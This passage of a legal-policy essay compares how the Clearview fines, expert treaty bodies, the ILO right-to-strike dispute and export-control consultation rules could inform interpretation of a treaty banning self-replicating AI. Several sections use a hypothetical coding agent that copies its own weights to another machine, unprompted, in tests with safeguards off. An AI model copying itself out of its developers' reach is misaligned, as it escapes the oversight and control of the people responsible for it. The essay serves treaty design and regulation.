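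The abduction convention's incentives would be harder to copy in a ban on self-replicating AI. The two are alike in one respect, since every country would be exposed to a system that escaped from another's laboratory. But a government that interpreted the ban narrowly would keep the commercial benefits and share the danger with everyone else. Judges are not supposed to weigh such benefits, but governments appear before them as parties, write the domestic laws that judges apply, and can change those laws after losing.

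### Clearview and five regulators

The closest precedent for AI is the treatment of Clearview AI, an American company that copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of them to police and security agencies. Its software turns each face into a string of numbers, compares those numbers with the ones for a photograph the client uploads, and returns up to 120 of the closest matches with links to their source pages. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day, according to *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal's decision and the first British court ruling on the company.

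Authorities applied the GDPR, or the nearly identical version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, to Clearview. Because Clearview has no office in the EU or Britain, the law covers it only if its use of people's data is "related to" monitoring their behaviour there. A single face search might seem more like looking somebody up in a directory than monitoring them.

France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, answered this objection in *Decision n° MED 2021-134 of 1st November 2021* (2021), which ordered Clearview to stop. It reasoned that search results combining photographs with the pages they appeared on can reveal a person's habits and preferences, and that choosing to post a photograph is itself behaviour. Clients can also repeat a search to see what has changed. Monitoring need not be the company's purpose, the CNIL added, because the law requires only a link to it. Having established that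 the law applied, the regulator found that Clearview had neither consent nor any other legal basis for collecting the images.

Other authorities reached the same result. Italy's authority imposed the first fine. It also banned Clearview from scraping more data on people in Italy and ordered it to erase the data it had on them, according to *Facial recognition* (2022), a summary from the EDPB, the board that brings the EU's privacy regulators together. Greece's authority issued a similar ban and deletion order (EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022)). France's authority followed its order with a fine, then imposed another when Clearview sent no proof of compliance within two months (EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023)). The Dutch authority imposed the largest fine and four orders backed by further penalties (EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*).

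| Country | Date of decision | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) |
| Greece | 13 July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for not complying | 13 April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million |

The four EU countries agreed on what the law meant but not on how to set penalties. Greece imposed the same initial fine as France, which has more than six times as many people. Austria's authority found that Clearview had broken the law but imposed neither a fine nor a ban on operating there, according to Biometric Update.

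None of these authorities ranked above the others. When a company has its main office in an EU country, that country's regulator normally leads the case, but Clearview had no EU office, so each authority could act on its own territory. Their agreement is therefore encouraging, but they did not reach it independently. The CNIL relied on information from its European counterparts, and allied campaign groups had filed complaints in several countries. The authorities also heard little from Clearview, which skipped its French sanction hearing and never responded in the Greek case.

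### The British appeals

Clearview did appeal in Britain, and it won at the first stage. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed with the regulators that the company's work was related to monitoring, but overturned the fine on a ground that had made no difference on the continent. The GDPR excludes activities outside the scope of EU law. Britain's Information Commissioner had accepted that this exclusion covered foreign governments, and the tribunal decided that it also covered Clearview's service to their police and security agencies.

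In October 2025 a higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). It rejected both sides' interpretations of the exclusion and held that the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control, so a private company does not escape the law by serving foreign police. It also read "monitoring" broadly, holding that the term can include automatically collecting and sorting data that somebody may later use to profile a person, even if no human is watching.

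The ruling restored the Commissioner's power to act but sent the question of whether Clearview had broken the law back to the lower tribunal. Clearview then obtained permission to appeal (ICO (2025), in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*), and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The court also has to consider whether the company's work is related to its clients' monitoring and, if so, whether serving foreign states exempts it. The campaign group Privacy International, which supports the Commissioner, argues that the appeal fails entirely if Clearview itself monitors people (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m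 pound UK fine*). No judgment had been reported by early December.

The Court of Appeal is interpreting both the British law and the EU law it came from, but since Brexit it can no longer refer such a question to the EU's Court of Justice. If it sides with Clearview, the same words could protect people in the EU but not in Britain. According to noyb, an Austrian digital rights group, Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions, so the Court of Justice has had no opportunity to settle the point in this dispute.

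### Agreement without payment

The fines in the four EU countries total €95.7 million. The Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of them by April 2025 (*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators*, Solomon, 2025). British officials cannot collect their fine while the appeals continue.

Greece's consulate in New York tried to deliver the decision to Clearview, but nobody from the company came to receive it. The Greek authority told Solomon that it cannot collect the fine because Clearview has no economic activity in Europe, and there is no treaty under which American authorities would collect it instead. The authority never expected Clearview to pay, and a Greek official described the fine as a way to "name and shame" the company.

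None of this reflects a disagreement about meaning. A final interpreter would have given Greece a more authoritative decision, but that decision would still have gone undelivered in New York. The AI Act's separate ban on building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping is similarly hard to enforce against any company that keeps its staff and money outside the EU.

Clearview has responded more to legal pressure in the United States. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company could not delete French residents' data because a public photograph does not show whether somebody is French. Yet after a settlement in Illinois in May 2022, it blocked searches of photographs whose location data placed them in that state. It also stopped processing faces from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. These filters miss many photographs, since only about 2%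 of the images carried location data, but no European authority is known to have obtained as much.

European authorities have therefore turned to people and businesses within their reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and began to investigate whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

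A red-line treaty could close part of this gap by requiring each party to collect the others' fines. But a court asked to seize a local company's money for a foreign regulator would probably ask whether the regulator had interpreted the ban correctly. The treaty would have to say whether the court may review that interpretation, or each attempt to collect a fine could become another dispute about what the ban means.

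## Whether states accept the readings of expert bodies

A treaty without its own court can still have a central interpreter if it creates an expert treaty body, a committee of independent experts that monitors how governments apply the treaty. The committee gives national judges and officials one reading to consult but usually cannot make them follow it, so its influence depends on whether governments and courts accept readings they dislike.

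### What a committee's reading is worth

The Human Rights Committee has 18 members and monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty. It reviews governments' reports, publishes general comments on what the Covenant means, and considers complaints from individuals against states that have accepted this procedure in a separate protocol. The protocol calls the Committee's conclusions on those complaints "views", which sounds more like advice than judgment.

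The Human Rights Committee's *General Comment No 33* (2008) concedes that the committee is not, as such, a judicial body, but calls its views "an authoritative determination" and argues that good faith obliges states to cooperate with it. The comment also admits that some governments have rejected the committee's views, in some cases after taking a full part in the procedure.

An earlier draft went further and suggested that the committee's decisions, or governments' acquiescence in them, could count as subsequent practice under the Vienna Convention. The committee's eighteen experts could then have established the parties' agreement on what the treaty meant. The United States and other governments objected, and the committee dropped the claim.

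The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018) cites this episode to confirm that a committee's reading is not in itself an agreement or practice of the parties. But it can prompt one. In 2002 another UN committee decided that a treaty on economic and social rights implied a right to water, which the treaty doesn't mention. In 2015 the General Assembly adopted the committee's definition of that right without a vote. The Commission thought this might amount to an agreement on the treaty's meaning, if all the parties had really accepted the definition.

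A state's silence counts for less when it follows an expert body's reading than when it follows another government's. Under the Commission's conclusion 13, nobody should presume from silence that a state accepts the expert body's reading. This is fair, since few foreign ministries could answer every committee document, but it also means that a committee can repeat a reading for decades without binding anyone.

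### "Great weight" in the World Court

In 2010, the International Court of Justice first explained how it treats such readings. The case concerned Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman who had lived in Congo for three decades when the government jailed and expelled him. The Court found that Congo had violated the Covenant, and noted that the Human Rights Committee's decisions supported its interpretation. It said that it should give "great weight" to the reading of a body created to supervise the treaty, for the sake of clarity, consistency and legal security, but that it had no obligation to follow the committee.

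In 2021 the International Court of Justice chose not to follow the expert committee for the UN convention against racial discrimination. The United Arab Emirates had broken off relations with Qatar in 2017 and told Qataris to leave within 14 days. Qatar sued under the convention, which covers distinctions based on "national or ethnic origin". The committee had long held that treating people differently because of their citizenship could be discrimination if the treatment had no legitimate aim or was disproportionate. The Court considered this position but ended Qatar's case by deciding, by eleven votes to six, that "national origin" refers to a person's origin at birth and does not include current nationality.

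In *Diallo*, the committee's reading confirmed the result the Court had already reached from the text. In the Qatari case, the Court read the text differently from the committee and kept its own reading. So neither judgment shows that "great weight" is enough to make judges accept an expert reading they would otherwise have rejected.

### General Comment 24 and the reservations

A state makes a reservation when it joins a treaty but excludes or alters some of its obligations under it. By November 1994, 46 of the Covenant's 127 parties had made 150 reservations between them, according to the Human Rights Committee's *CCPR General Comment No. 24* (1994). The Covenant forbids executing people for crimes they committed before they were 18, for example, but the United States had reserved the right to do so.

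Under general treaty law, governments check each other's reservations by objecting to them. The committee thought this worked badly for human rights, because a government is little affected when another state mistreats its own people. It therefore claimed the power to decide whether a reservation was compatible with the Covenant's purpose. It added that an incompatible reservation would generally be severable, so the state would remain bound by the Covenant without it. The European Court of Human Rights had held Switzerland bound without its reservation in 1988, but governments had agreed to obey that court's judgments.

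Three permanent members of the Security Council objected. The United States' *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)* accepted that the committee was right to worry about excessive reservations, but maintained that the country's reservations were part of its consent to the Covenant, so that if they were invalid, its whole ratification might be too. France argued that an incompatible reservation invalidated a state's consent and left it outside the treaty.

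The United Kingdom replied more politely in its *Observations on General Comment No. 24 (52)*, writing that general comments "command great respect" but are "not legally binding". It accepted that the committee might have to form an opinion about a reservation to do its work, but denied that this opinion could determine a state's obligations.

The three governments had a strong argument about consent, since severance can hold a state to terms it expressly refused. But in 1995 the committee told the United States that its reservation on juvenile executions was incompatible with the Covenant. If the committee was right about that and the American government was right about severance, the United States might not have been a party at all. Neither wanted that result, so the United States stayed in the treaty and kept the reservation. It stopped executing juvenile offenders in 2005, when its own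 Supreme Court found the practice unconstitutional.

The committee applied its reading against Trinidad and Tobago, which had entered a reservation to stop it from hearing complaints from prisoners on death row. In 1999 the committee set the reservation aside and accepted a prisoner's complaint. The government withdrew from the complaints procedure the following year, so nobody in the country could use it anymore.

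General Comment 24 survived in a weaker form because other lawyers revised it. In 1996 Alain Pellet, who led the International Law Commission's work on reservations, concluded that human rights treaties should follow the same general rules as other treaties. The Commission's final guide, in 2011, accepted that expert bodies may assess reservations, but gave those assessments no more legal force than the bodies' other findings. It also kept severance as a presumption, so a state whose reservation is invalid remains bound by the treaty without the reservation, unless it makes clear that it would rather not be bound at all. Allowing for the state's intention in this way answered the objection about consent, which the committee's version had not done.

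### The right to strike

The other dispute lasted longer and ended in court. It arose in the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which employers and unions vote alongside governments. The ILO's Convention 87, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association, has 158 ratifications (Novitz and Hendy, 2026, *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards*). It protects the right of workers' organisations to arrange their "activities" and "programmes" but never mentions strikes.

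The ILO's Committee of Experts, a panel of 20 independent jurists, gradually read a right to strike into the convention. In 1959 it saw a "possibility" that banning strikes would breach the convention. In 1973 it called a general ban a considerable restriction on unions, and by 1992 it held that the right to organise activities "includes recourse to strikes". It also developed detailed rules, including on which essential services a government may exempt from the right to strike.

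Employers began to challenge this reading openly in 1989. Many labour historians link the timing to the end of the Cold War, during which Western employers had found the experts' criticism of communist governments useful. The employers also had legal arguments. The convention did not mention strikes, several governments had said during the drafting that it was not about them, and the ILO's constitution assigned disputes over interpretation to the International Court of Justice, not to the experts.

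Each year a conference committee of governments, employers and unions discusses a list of countries that the experts have criticised. In 2012 the employers refused to discuss cases that involved the unwritten right to strike. Employers and unions could not agree on a list, so the committee held no public examination of cases under any labour convention that year. It resumed its work the next year, but has since left strikes out of its conclusions on Convention 87. The experts continued to apply their reading, and in 2014 acknowledged that their opinions were not binding.

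In November 2023 the ILO's Governing Body voted to ask the Court whether the convention protects the right to strike. CEBRI's *The Right to Strike* gives the vote as 33 to 21, with two abstentions. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the employers' federation (IOE) said it acknowledged such a right but wanted negotiations to settle its scope. The unions had also proposed asking whether the experts were competent to derive the right from the convention and define its limits, but the Governing Body removed that question before the vote.

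The International Court of Justice heard arguments from 6 to 8 October 2025. The following May, in *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), it held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike.

They started with the text and found that a strike falls within the ordinary meaning of a union's "activities". They then asked whether governments' conduct showed agreement on this reading. A significant majority had accepted it, but several others clearly opposed it, so there was no agreement among all the parties.

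The Court next considered the two UN human rights covenants, one of which expressly protects strikes. Only four parties to Convention 87 belonged to neither covenant, and none had objected to the experts' reading. The Court took this as evidence of a common understanding. It gave "great weight" to the ILO's supervisory bodies only to confirm the conclusion it had already reached.

The Court's use of the covenants is the most doubtful step. Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland told the Court that Convention 87 does not protect strikes. A government can accept a right to strike under one treaty and deny that another contains it, especially if the second brings closer supervision. The four dissenting judges criticised this use of the covenants. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but questions the Court's treatment of state consent.

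The Court therefore supported the experts' reading that the right to strike is protected, but it did not address the precise content of the right or the conditions for exercising it. Employers can now concede the right and still dispute the experts' detailed rules. The unions expect full supervision to resume, according to STTK's *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected* (2026). The Governing Body was due to take up the opinion in November, according to UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026).

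Agreement on the reading would not guarantee compliance either. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) cites a union survey that found restrictions or bans on strikes in 131 countries in 2025, or 87% of those surveyed.

### Why some readings last

A court can end a dispute, but it doesn't always side with the experts. The Court agreed with the ILO's experts on their main point but disagreed with the race discrimination committee. The Human Rights Covenant has no clause sending disputes to the Court, which is one reason nobody resolved the argument over American reservations. Even where a referral is possible, it may not happen for a long time. The ILO's constitution already let the Governing Body consult the Court when the employers first objected in 1989, but it took 34 years to assemble a majority for doing so.

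During those years, the European and Inter-American human rights courts both cited the ILO's reading of Convention 87 when they protected strikes under their own treaties. The International Court of Justice then cited the two courts as further confirmation of that reading. This confirmation is partly circular, because the two courts had themselves relied in part on the ILO's bodies. But it made the reading harder to abandon, since rejecting it would by then have cast doubt on court decisions as well as one committee's reports.

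National courts can give a committee's findings legal force that the treaty doesn't give them. In 2014 the UN committee on discrimination against women found in favour of Ángela González Carreño, whose former husband had killed their daughter during a visit. Spain's government refused to compensate her, but in 2018 the country's Supreme Court ordered the state to pay her €600,000. Ireland's Supreme Court, by contrast, declined in 2002 to give effect to the Human Rights Committee's views on a prisoner's trial. Much of the difference comes from how each constitution treats international law.

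A reading is more likely to last if it is well reasoned, because others can adopt the reasons without accepting the committee's authority. The ILO experts had tied strikes to the words "organise" and "activities", and the Court built its own argument on the same article. The Court also counted state practice as supporting evidence, since most governments, though not all, had accepted the reading. Its conclusion would have been harder to justify if most had sided with the employers.

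### Facts about a model and the meaning of a rule

An AI safety institute or the UN's scientific panel on AI has different expertise from these committees. It can establish that the coding agent copied its weights to another machine in nine of a hundred tests, but not what the states meant by "explicit" or "significantly". The UN panel's mandate is consistent with this limit, since its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

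The International Law Commission calls what expert bodies produce "pronouncements", a term that covers both factual and normative assessments. For AI it would be better to keep the two separate. If an institute announces that a company has crossed a red line, a government that dislikes the legal conclusion has a reason to attack the measurement too. Governments can disagree about the law and still rely on the same facts if the institute reports only the nine copies and the conditions of the test.

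Technical findings can't be separated from legal interpretation when a ban uses the words "capable of". Suppose tests correctly show that an agent fails to copy itself in an hour, succeeds in ten hours, and succeeds in twenty minutes when a skilled engineer gives it extra tools. To say whether the agent is capable of replication, somebody has to decide how much time, help and tooling should count. Engineers know which conditions are realistic, but how much risk the ban tolerates is a legal and political choice. An institute that picks a standard test makes part of that choice, even if it doesn't mean to interpret the ban.

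The law of the sea has a partial solution to this problem. Coastal states can claim the seabed beyond 200 nautical miles if it meets a definition that mixes geology with law. The extent of a claim can depend on whether an underwater feature is a "submarine ridge" or a natural component of the continental margin. A commission of 21 specialists in geology, geophysics and hydrography examines each claim and makes recommendations. Under the treaty, limits that a state sets on the basis of these recommendations are final and binding, although the recommendations alone are not.

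A red-line treaty could likewise let a technical body set the conditions for testing whether a system is "capable" and make the results under those conditions conclusive on that question. The parties would decide in advance how cautious the tests should be, for example by requiring that safeguards be turned off. They could have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to object to a proposed test, after which silence would count as acceptance. This would reverse the usual presumption that silence is not acceptance, but only for states that had agreed to the change. Objections could go to a court or a vote of the parties, with the proposed test applying in the meantime.

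The ILO's experience also shows why it matters who sits on the supervising body. AI companies have knowledge the body would need, so there is a good case for hearing them. But if its agenda required their consent, as the ILO's 2012 list of cases needed the employers' agreement, a company that disliked one reading could stop the body from examining anyone.

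## Whether consultation rules stop the laxest reading from winning

Export control regimes have neither a court nor an expert committee to interpret their rules. The member governments agree on a list of sensitive goods, such as machine tools that can shape parts for nuclear weapons, and promise to license exports of them. Each government decides for itself whether a particular sale is too dangerous, so a buyer refused by one government can try a supplier in a laxer country. To prevent this, most regimes have a no-undercut rule, a commitment not to approve an export that another member has refused, at least without consulting that member first.

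There are four main regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. None is legally binding, and all four decide by consensus.

### From refusal to consultation

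Suppose a foreign laboratory orders a centrifugal separator, a machine that can concentrate either vaccines or germs, from a German company. German officials suspect a weapons programme, refuse the licence and notify the other members of the Australia Group. The laboratory then tries a Japanese company.

Before approving the sale, Japanese officials must check whether another member has refused an "essentially identical" export. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), equipment meets this test if it has the same or similar specifications and performance and goes to the same recipient. If the officials find a match, they consult Germany, which can explain what it knows about the laboratory. Japan then makes its own decision, which the guidelines call its "sole and sovereign judgment".

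The definition is easy to get around. If the laboratory orders through a new trading company, the consignee is different, and an official who reads the rule literally will find no match. The rule also excludes refusals under catch-all controls, which let governments stop unlisted goods.

The guidelines don't require Japan to justify an approval. Under the EU's stricter 2021 regulation on dual-use exports, a member state that approves a sale another member state has refused must explain its decision to the others.

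The table compares the four regimes' published rules. It draws on the guidelines, the MTCR's answers to common questions, the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), and the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), in which the NSG describes its own procedures.

| Regime | How long a refusal counts | Consultation before approval? | Undercutting |
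|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (dual-use goods) | No period given | Yes | Allowed after consultation |
| Australia Group | Until it expires or the government rescinds it; no period given | Yes | Allowed after consultation |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No period given | Yes | Allowed after consultation |
| Wassenaar Arrangement (sensitive dual-use goods) | Three years | No | Allowed, but the seller's government tells all members within 60 days, preferably 30 |

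Three of the regimes therefore require consultation, but none requires agreement.

### How often members undercut each other

Nobody outside the regimes knows how often undercutting happens, and in 2002 the members couldn't have worked it out either. The most detailed public data are in *Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The three regimes with a no-undercut rule did not collect information on approved exports, so members could not compare approvals with refusals. Wassenaar collected this information for sensitive goods, but only every six months and in totals too broad to reveal individual sales. A State Department official told the auditors that members did not need to share approvals because they policed themselves and trusted each other.

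The record of refusals was incomplete too. Members had reported 951 refusals, 66% of them from three countries. In each regime, between 45% and 65% of members had never reported any. Some may have had nothing to report, but officials in Australia, France and Japan discouraged companies from applying for licences they were likely to refuse. These informal refusals left no notice for other governments to check.

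Australia Group members even disagreed about which licence refusals to report. The United States refused 27 licences to export goods on the group's list to countries including China, India and Syria, and did not notify the group. The State Department said it did not have to report these refusals because they were based on concerns other than chemical and biological weapons. The group's secretariat thought members should report every refusal of a listed item.

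Delays in sharing refusals created another gap. The chair of one regime told GAO that a month was more than enough time for a refused buyer to find another supplier. At the time, the MTCR sent out notices of refusals monthly, on paper, while the NSG's electronic system took two days on average. These figures are 24 years old, and the regimes may have improved since. For example, according to the NSG's 2026 account, its members now report the nuclear exports to India that they approve.

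### When the lax reading became the rule

A dispute over fast computers shows how a lax practice can spread even when every country uses the same list. In early 2002, Wassenaar's threshold for controlling a computer was 28,000 million theoretical operations per second. The United States formally used the same threshold but had an exception that let companies sell much faster machines to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence. In January it announced that it would raise the exception's limit from 85,000 to 190,000. Several members accused it of acting alone, against the goal of common controls. In September the members agreed to raise the shared threshold to 190,000.

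The government with the most permissive practice did not have to persuade the others before it acted, and eight months later its figure was the common rule. The members may just have accepted that computers were getting faster and the old figure was obsolete. But the sequence would still worry anyone drafting a threshold for AI, where capabilities change at least as quickly.

The MTCR had a similar dispute over the word "capable", which also appears in the proposed ban on self-replicating AI. Its strictest controls apply to missiles capable of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to sell the United Arab Emirates a cruise missile that the United States thought crossed this threshold. The members later defined range by a missile's design, regardless of its owner's operational restrictions. An AI safety institute applies the same reasoning if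 it ignores removable safeguards when deciding what a coding agent is capable of.

### Russia's fuel for Tarapur

The best-known disagreements among nuclear suppliers concern reactors and fuel rather than dual-use goods. They show what happens when a seller consults the other members and they object, although none involved one member approving a sale that another had refused.

Since 1992 the NSG's members have agreed to supply nuclear goods to countries without nuclear weapons only if the buyer accepts international inspections, known as safeguards, at all its nuclear facilities. They counted India as such a country for this purpose, although it had tested a bomb. India accepted inspections at only some facilities, including the Tarapur power station. The IAEA's *Communication of 29 April 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1996), in which Russia set out the guidelines it had agreed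 to follow, includes an exception for exports "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities". The exception does not specify who decides whether an export is essential.

In 2000 Russia agreed to sell India uranium fuel for its Tarapur reactors, arguing that they needed it to operate safely. This argument is weak because a reactor without fuel stops producing electricity but doesn't become unsafe. If fuel counts as a safety measure, the safety exception covers every reactor in operation.

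At a special meeting in December 2000, 32 of the 34 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) declared that Russia's sale of uranium fuel to India would be inconsistent with its commitments. Russia shipped the fuel anyway. State Department spokesman Reeker (2001) called the shipment a violation in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, and several countries and the EU sent formal protests. The NSG had no means of stopping the sale or punishing Russia.

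Russia used the exception again in 2006. The United States, which by then also wanted nuclear trade with India, called the new deal premature because India had not yet taken the steps it had promised, according to Frontline. India's *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs* (2006) maintained that there was no violation. In 2008 the NSG's members agreed to allow exports to India's inspected civilian facilities. This was more honest than stretching the word "safe", because everybody could see that the rule had changed and every member had consented.

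### China's reactors at Chashma

Pakistan, like India, accepts inspections at only some of its nuclear facilities. When China joined the NSG in 2004, it had already contracted to build two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. The guidelines allowed these because they exempt agreements that a country made before joining. People who were present told the Carnegie Endowment (2011) that China had listed the exports it still planned under its old agreement with Pakistan, and said it would sell no reactors beyond those two.

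In February 2010 the two governments signed an agreement to finance a third and a fourth reactor. Ten members asked China to explain the deal at that year's plenary meeting, according to The Washington Times (2010). An American official told Arms Control Today that the new reactors appeared to go beyond what the NSG had accepted in 2004. In 2011 a diplomat told The Express Tribune that China considered both reactors part of the earlier agreement and did not think it had to say more. Western governments raised the matter again in 2012 without success (Dahl, 2012).

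The exemption can be read narrowly or broadly. An agreement that names two reactors clearly does not cover a fourth, but a general promise to cooperate on nuclear power might cover any number. If so, a country could sign one broad agreement before joining and remain exempt for decades. Russia had made a similar claim about reactors it was selling to India, citing a 1988 deal. The United States rejected that claim because the two sides had reached an understanding but never signed an official agreement, a State Department official told the Arms Control Association.

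The other members never agreed on a response to the Chashma sale. Global Issues' *White House Low-Key on China-Pakistan Nuke Deal* (2010) reported that Washington had its own reasons for restraint, including its need for Pakistan's help against the Taliban. Chashma's third reactor started supplying electricity in 2016 and the fourth in 2017. China has since supplied two larger reactors near Karachi, and work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began in late 2024.

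Both sellers were great powers with strong reasons to go ahead, and in each case the other members knew about the sale in advance. Consultation won't sway a government that has already chosen a convenient reading, but it works better when officials lack information. For example, a Japanese official who doesn't know why Germany refused the laboratory may well decide differently after a phone call.

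### What secrecy hides

The regimes keep their discussions confidential. The NSG says this lets members speak frankly, which is plausible, since a government may have learned about a suspicious laboratory from a spy. But confidentiality also makes the rules hard to evaluate. Outsiders find out when consultation fails to stop the sale of a nuclear power station, because the station can't be hidden, but they rarely hear about a sale that a government dropped after a private conversation. The public record therefore probably makes consultation look less effective than it is.

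Secrecy also hides the readings. After the 2010 meeting, the NSG's public statement mentioned only "briefings on developments concerning non-NSG States", which diplomats told The Hindu referred to Chashma. The statement did not say whether the members accepted China's reading. China could present their silence as consent, and its critics could deny having agreed. A company could not have learned from the statement what the guidelines permit.

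### Matching controls outside Wassenaar

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made consensus harder. Both countries belong to the NSG, the MTCR and Wassenaar, where any member can block a decision. The Swedish research institute SIPRI (2022) found that the war had made decisions in the MTCR even more difficult. European officials have blamed Russia for blocking new controls at Wassenaar.

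Like-minded governments have therefore coordinated outside it. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers, adopted their own restrictions in 2023. Britain, France, Spain and Canada introduced similar national controls on quantum computers and other technologies. In September 2024 the United States adopted similar controls and waived its licence requirement for many exports to countries with equivalent rules. A year later the European Commission added such items to the EU's common list, and the updated list has applied in all 27 member states since November 2025.

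The American waiver is a good incentive because countries that match the controls get easier trade. A small group can also act without Russia's permission. But countries with the same control lists can still make different decisions, and the strictest government may change its mind. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chip to China, after Washington had spent years urging its allies to tighten their controls.

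### A denial notice for the coding agent

An AI treaty could use the same procedure, though a developer refused under an AI prohibition looks for another regulator, whereas a buyer refused under export controls looks for another seller. Suppose a regulator adopts the safety institute's reading of the self-replication ban and refuses to let the coding agent onto its market. The developer then applies in a second country, where the industry ministry thinks a customer's signature is enough.

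Wassenaar's notices offer a starting point. For ordinary dual-use goods, they identify the item, the quantity, the destination and the reason for refusal, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996). A notice for an AI model would need different details:

| Part of the notice | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Model | Developer, version and a digital fingerprint of the weights |
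| Decision | No release in any form |
| Reading of the ban | "Capable" includes abilities that safeguards suppress |
| Evidence | The agent copied its weights to a second machine, unprompted, in a test with its safeguards off |
| Grounds for reconsidering | A second team finds that retraining has removed the ability |
| Duration | Until the regulator withdraws it, with a review every year |

The third entry is the most important addition, because it lets the ministry see whether its disagreement with the regulator is about the facts or the law. The regulator should send the notice within two working days to its counterparts in every country that has joined the treaty, and to the inspectorate if there is one. Refusals should not have an automatic expiry like Wassenaar's three-year limit, because a set of weights doesn't become safer with age.

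The ministry would have to consult the regulator before approving the agent, which would stay off the ministry's market for perhaps 30 days during the consultation. The ministry could then refuse the agent too, or approve it and publish its reasons. Many countries let companies release AI systems without prior approval, so there may be no application to delay. In those countries, the notice should oblige the authority to review the product and either restrict it or explain why not. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the Commission settle such disagreements between member states.

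The Australia Group's test for an identical export would fail here because it depends on who receives the export, and a coding agent may have a million customers. The fingerprint of the weights would not work alone either, because it changes completely if a developer alters a single number. An hour of extra training would therefore produce a formally new model. Regulators should treat any model built from the refused weights as the same model until the developer shows that the dangerous ability is gone.

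Developers would object that notices expose trade secrets. NSG members had the same worry in 2002, when the United States proposed that they report approved exports. A notice can omit weights and training methods, but the test results could help a competitor, and detailed instructions for making an agent copy itself could help an attacker. The regulator could publish its reading and its reasons and share the test details only with other regulators. That would not fully reassure a company whose main rival is based in one of the countries receiving those details. Companies might also avoid a notice by withdrawing an application just before it is refused, so regulators should report withdrawn applications as well.

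A more serious problem is that software is easy to copy. Chashma's third reactor took more than six years from the financing agreement to its first electricity, which gave other governments plenty of time to object. A 500-gigabyte file of weights can cross a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection in about 67 minutes. Wassenaar's practice of reporting an approval up to 60 days later would be useless. Even with consultation beforehand, one lax country's approval may be enough for the agent to reach users everywhere.

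Publishing model weights is the worst case for consultation rules. Under the nuclear guidelines that Russia submitted to the IAEA, technology controls do not apply to information already in the public domain. If an AI treaty copied that exemption, a developer could get around a refusal by posting the weights online from a country that allowed it. The treaty should instead treat a plan to publish weights as an export to every country and require consultation before the upload.

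## What happens when rival states hold opposite readings

Russia and China could act on their own readings of the nuclear suppliers' guidelines because no court had the power to rule against them. When no tribunal has jurisdiction, each state decides for itself what its obligations mean, which international lawyers call auto-interpretation. This is the usual situation between great powers, and it would almost certainly apply to any AI red line that the United States and China both accepted.

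The legal scholar Leo Gross pointed out in 1953 that interpreting a rule is different from deciding a dispute. Each government may interpret a treaty for itself, but its reading doesn't bind the other parties. If two governments disagree, both readings stand until they settle the matter or agree to let a judge decide it. In the meantime, each has to decide how to respond to the other's conduct.

### Acting on a disputed reading

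To act in good faith, a government needs a reading that an honest lawyer could reach from the text, and it should apply to itself the reading it applies to its rivals. The second requirement is often the more useful check, because clever lawyers can defend almost any reading, but few governments want to be bound by the strictest one they apply to others.

A 1978 dispute over airline routes shows what else the law allows. Pan American wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris, moving its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. A 1946 agreement between the United States and France didn't mention changes of aircraft in third countries. France took this to mean they were banned, and in May its police surrounded a Pan American plane at Orly airport and kept the passengers on board. American regulators responded with an order that would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights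 between Paris and Los Angeles. The two governments agreed to arbitration the day before the order would have taken effect.

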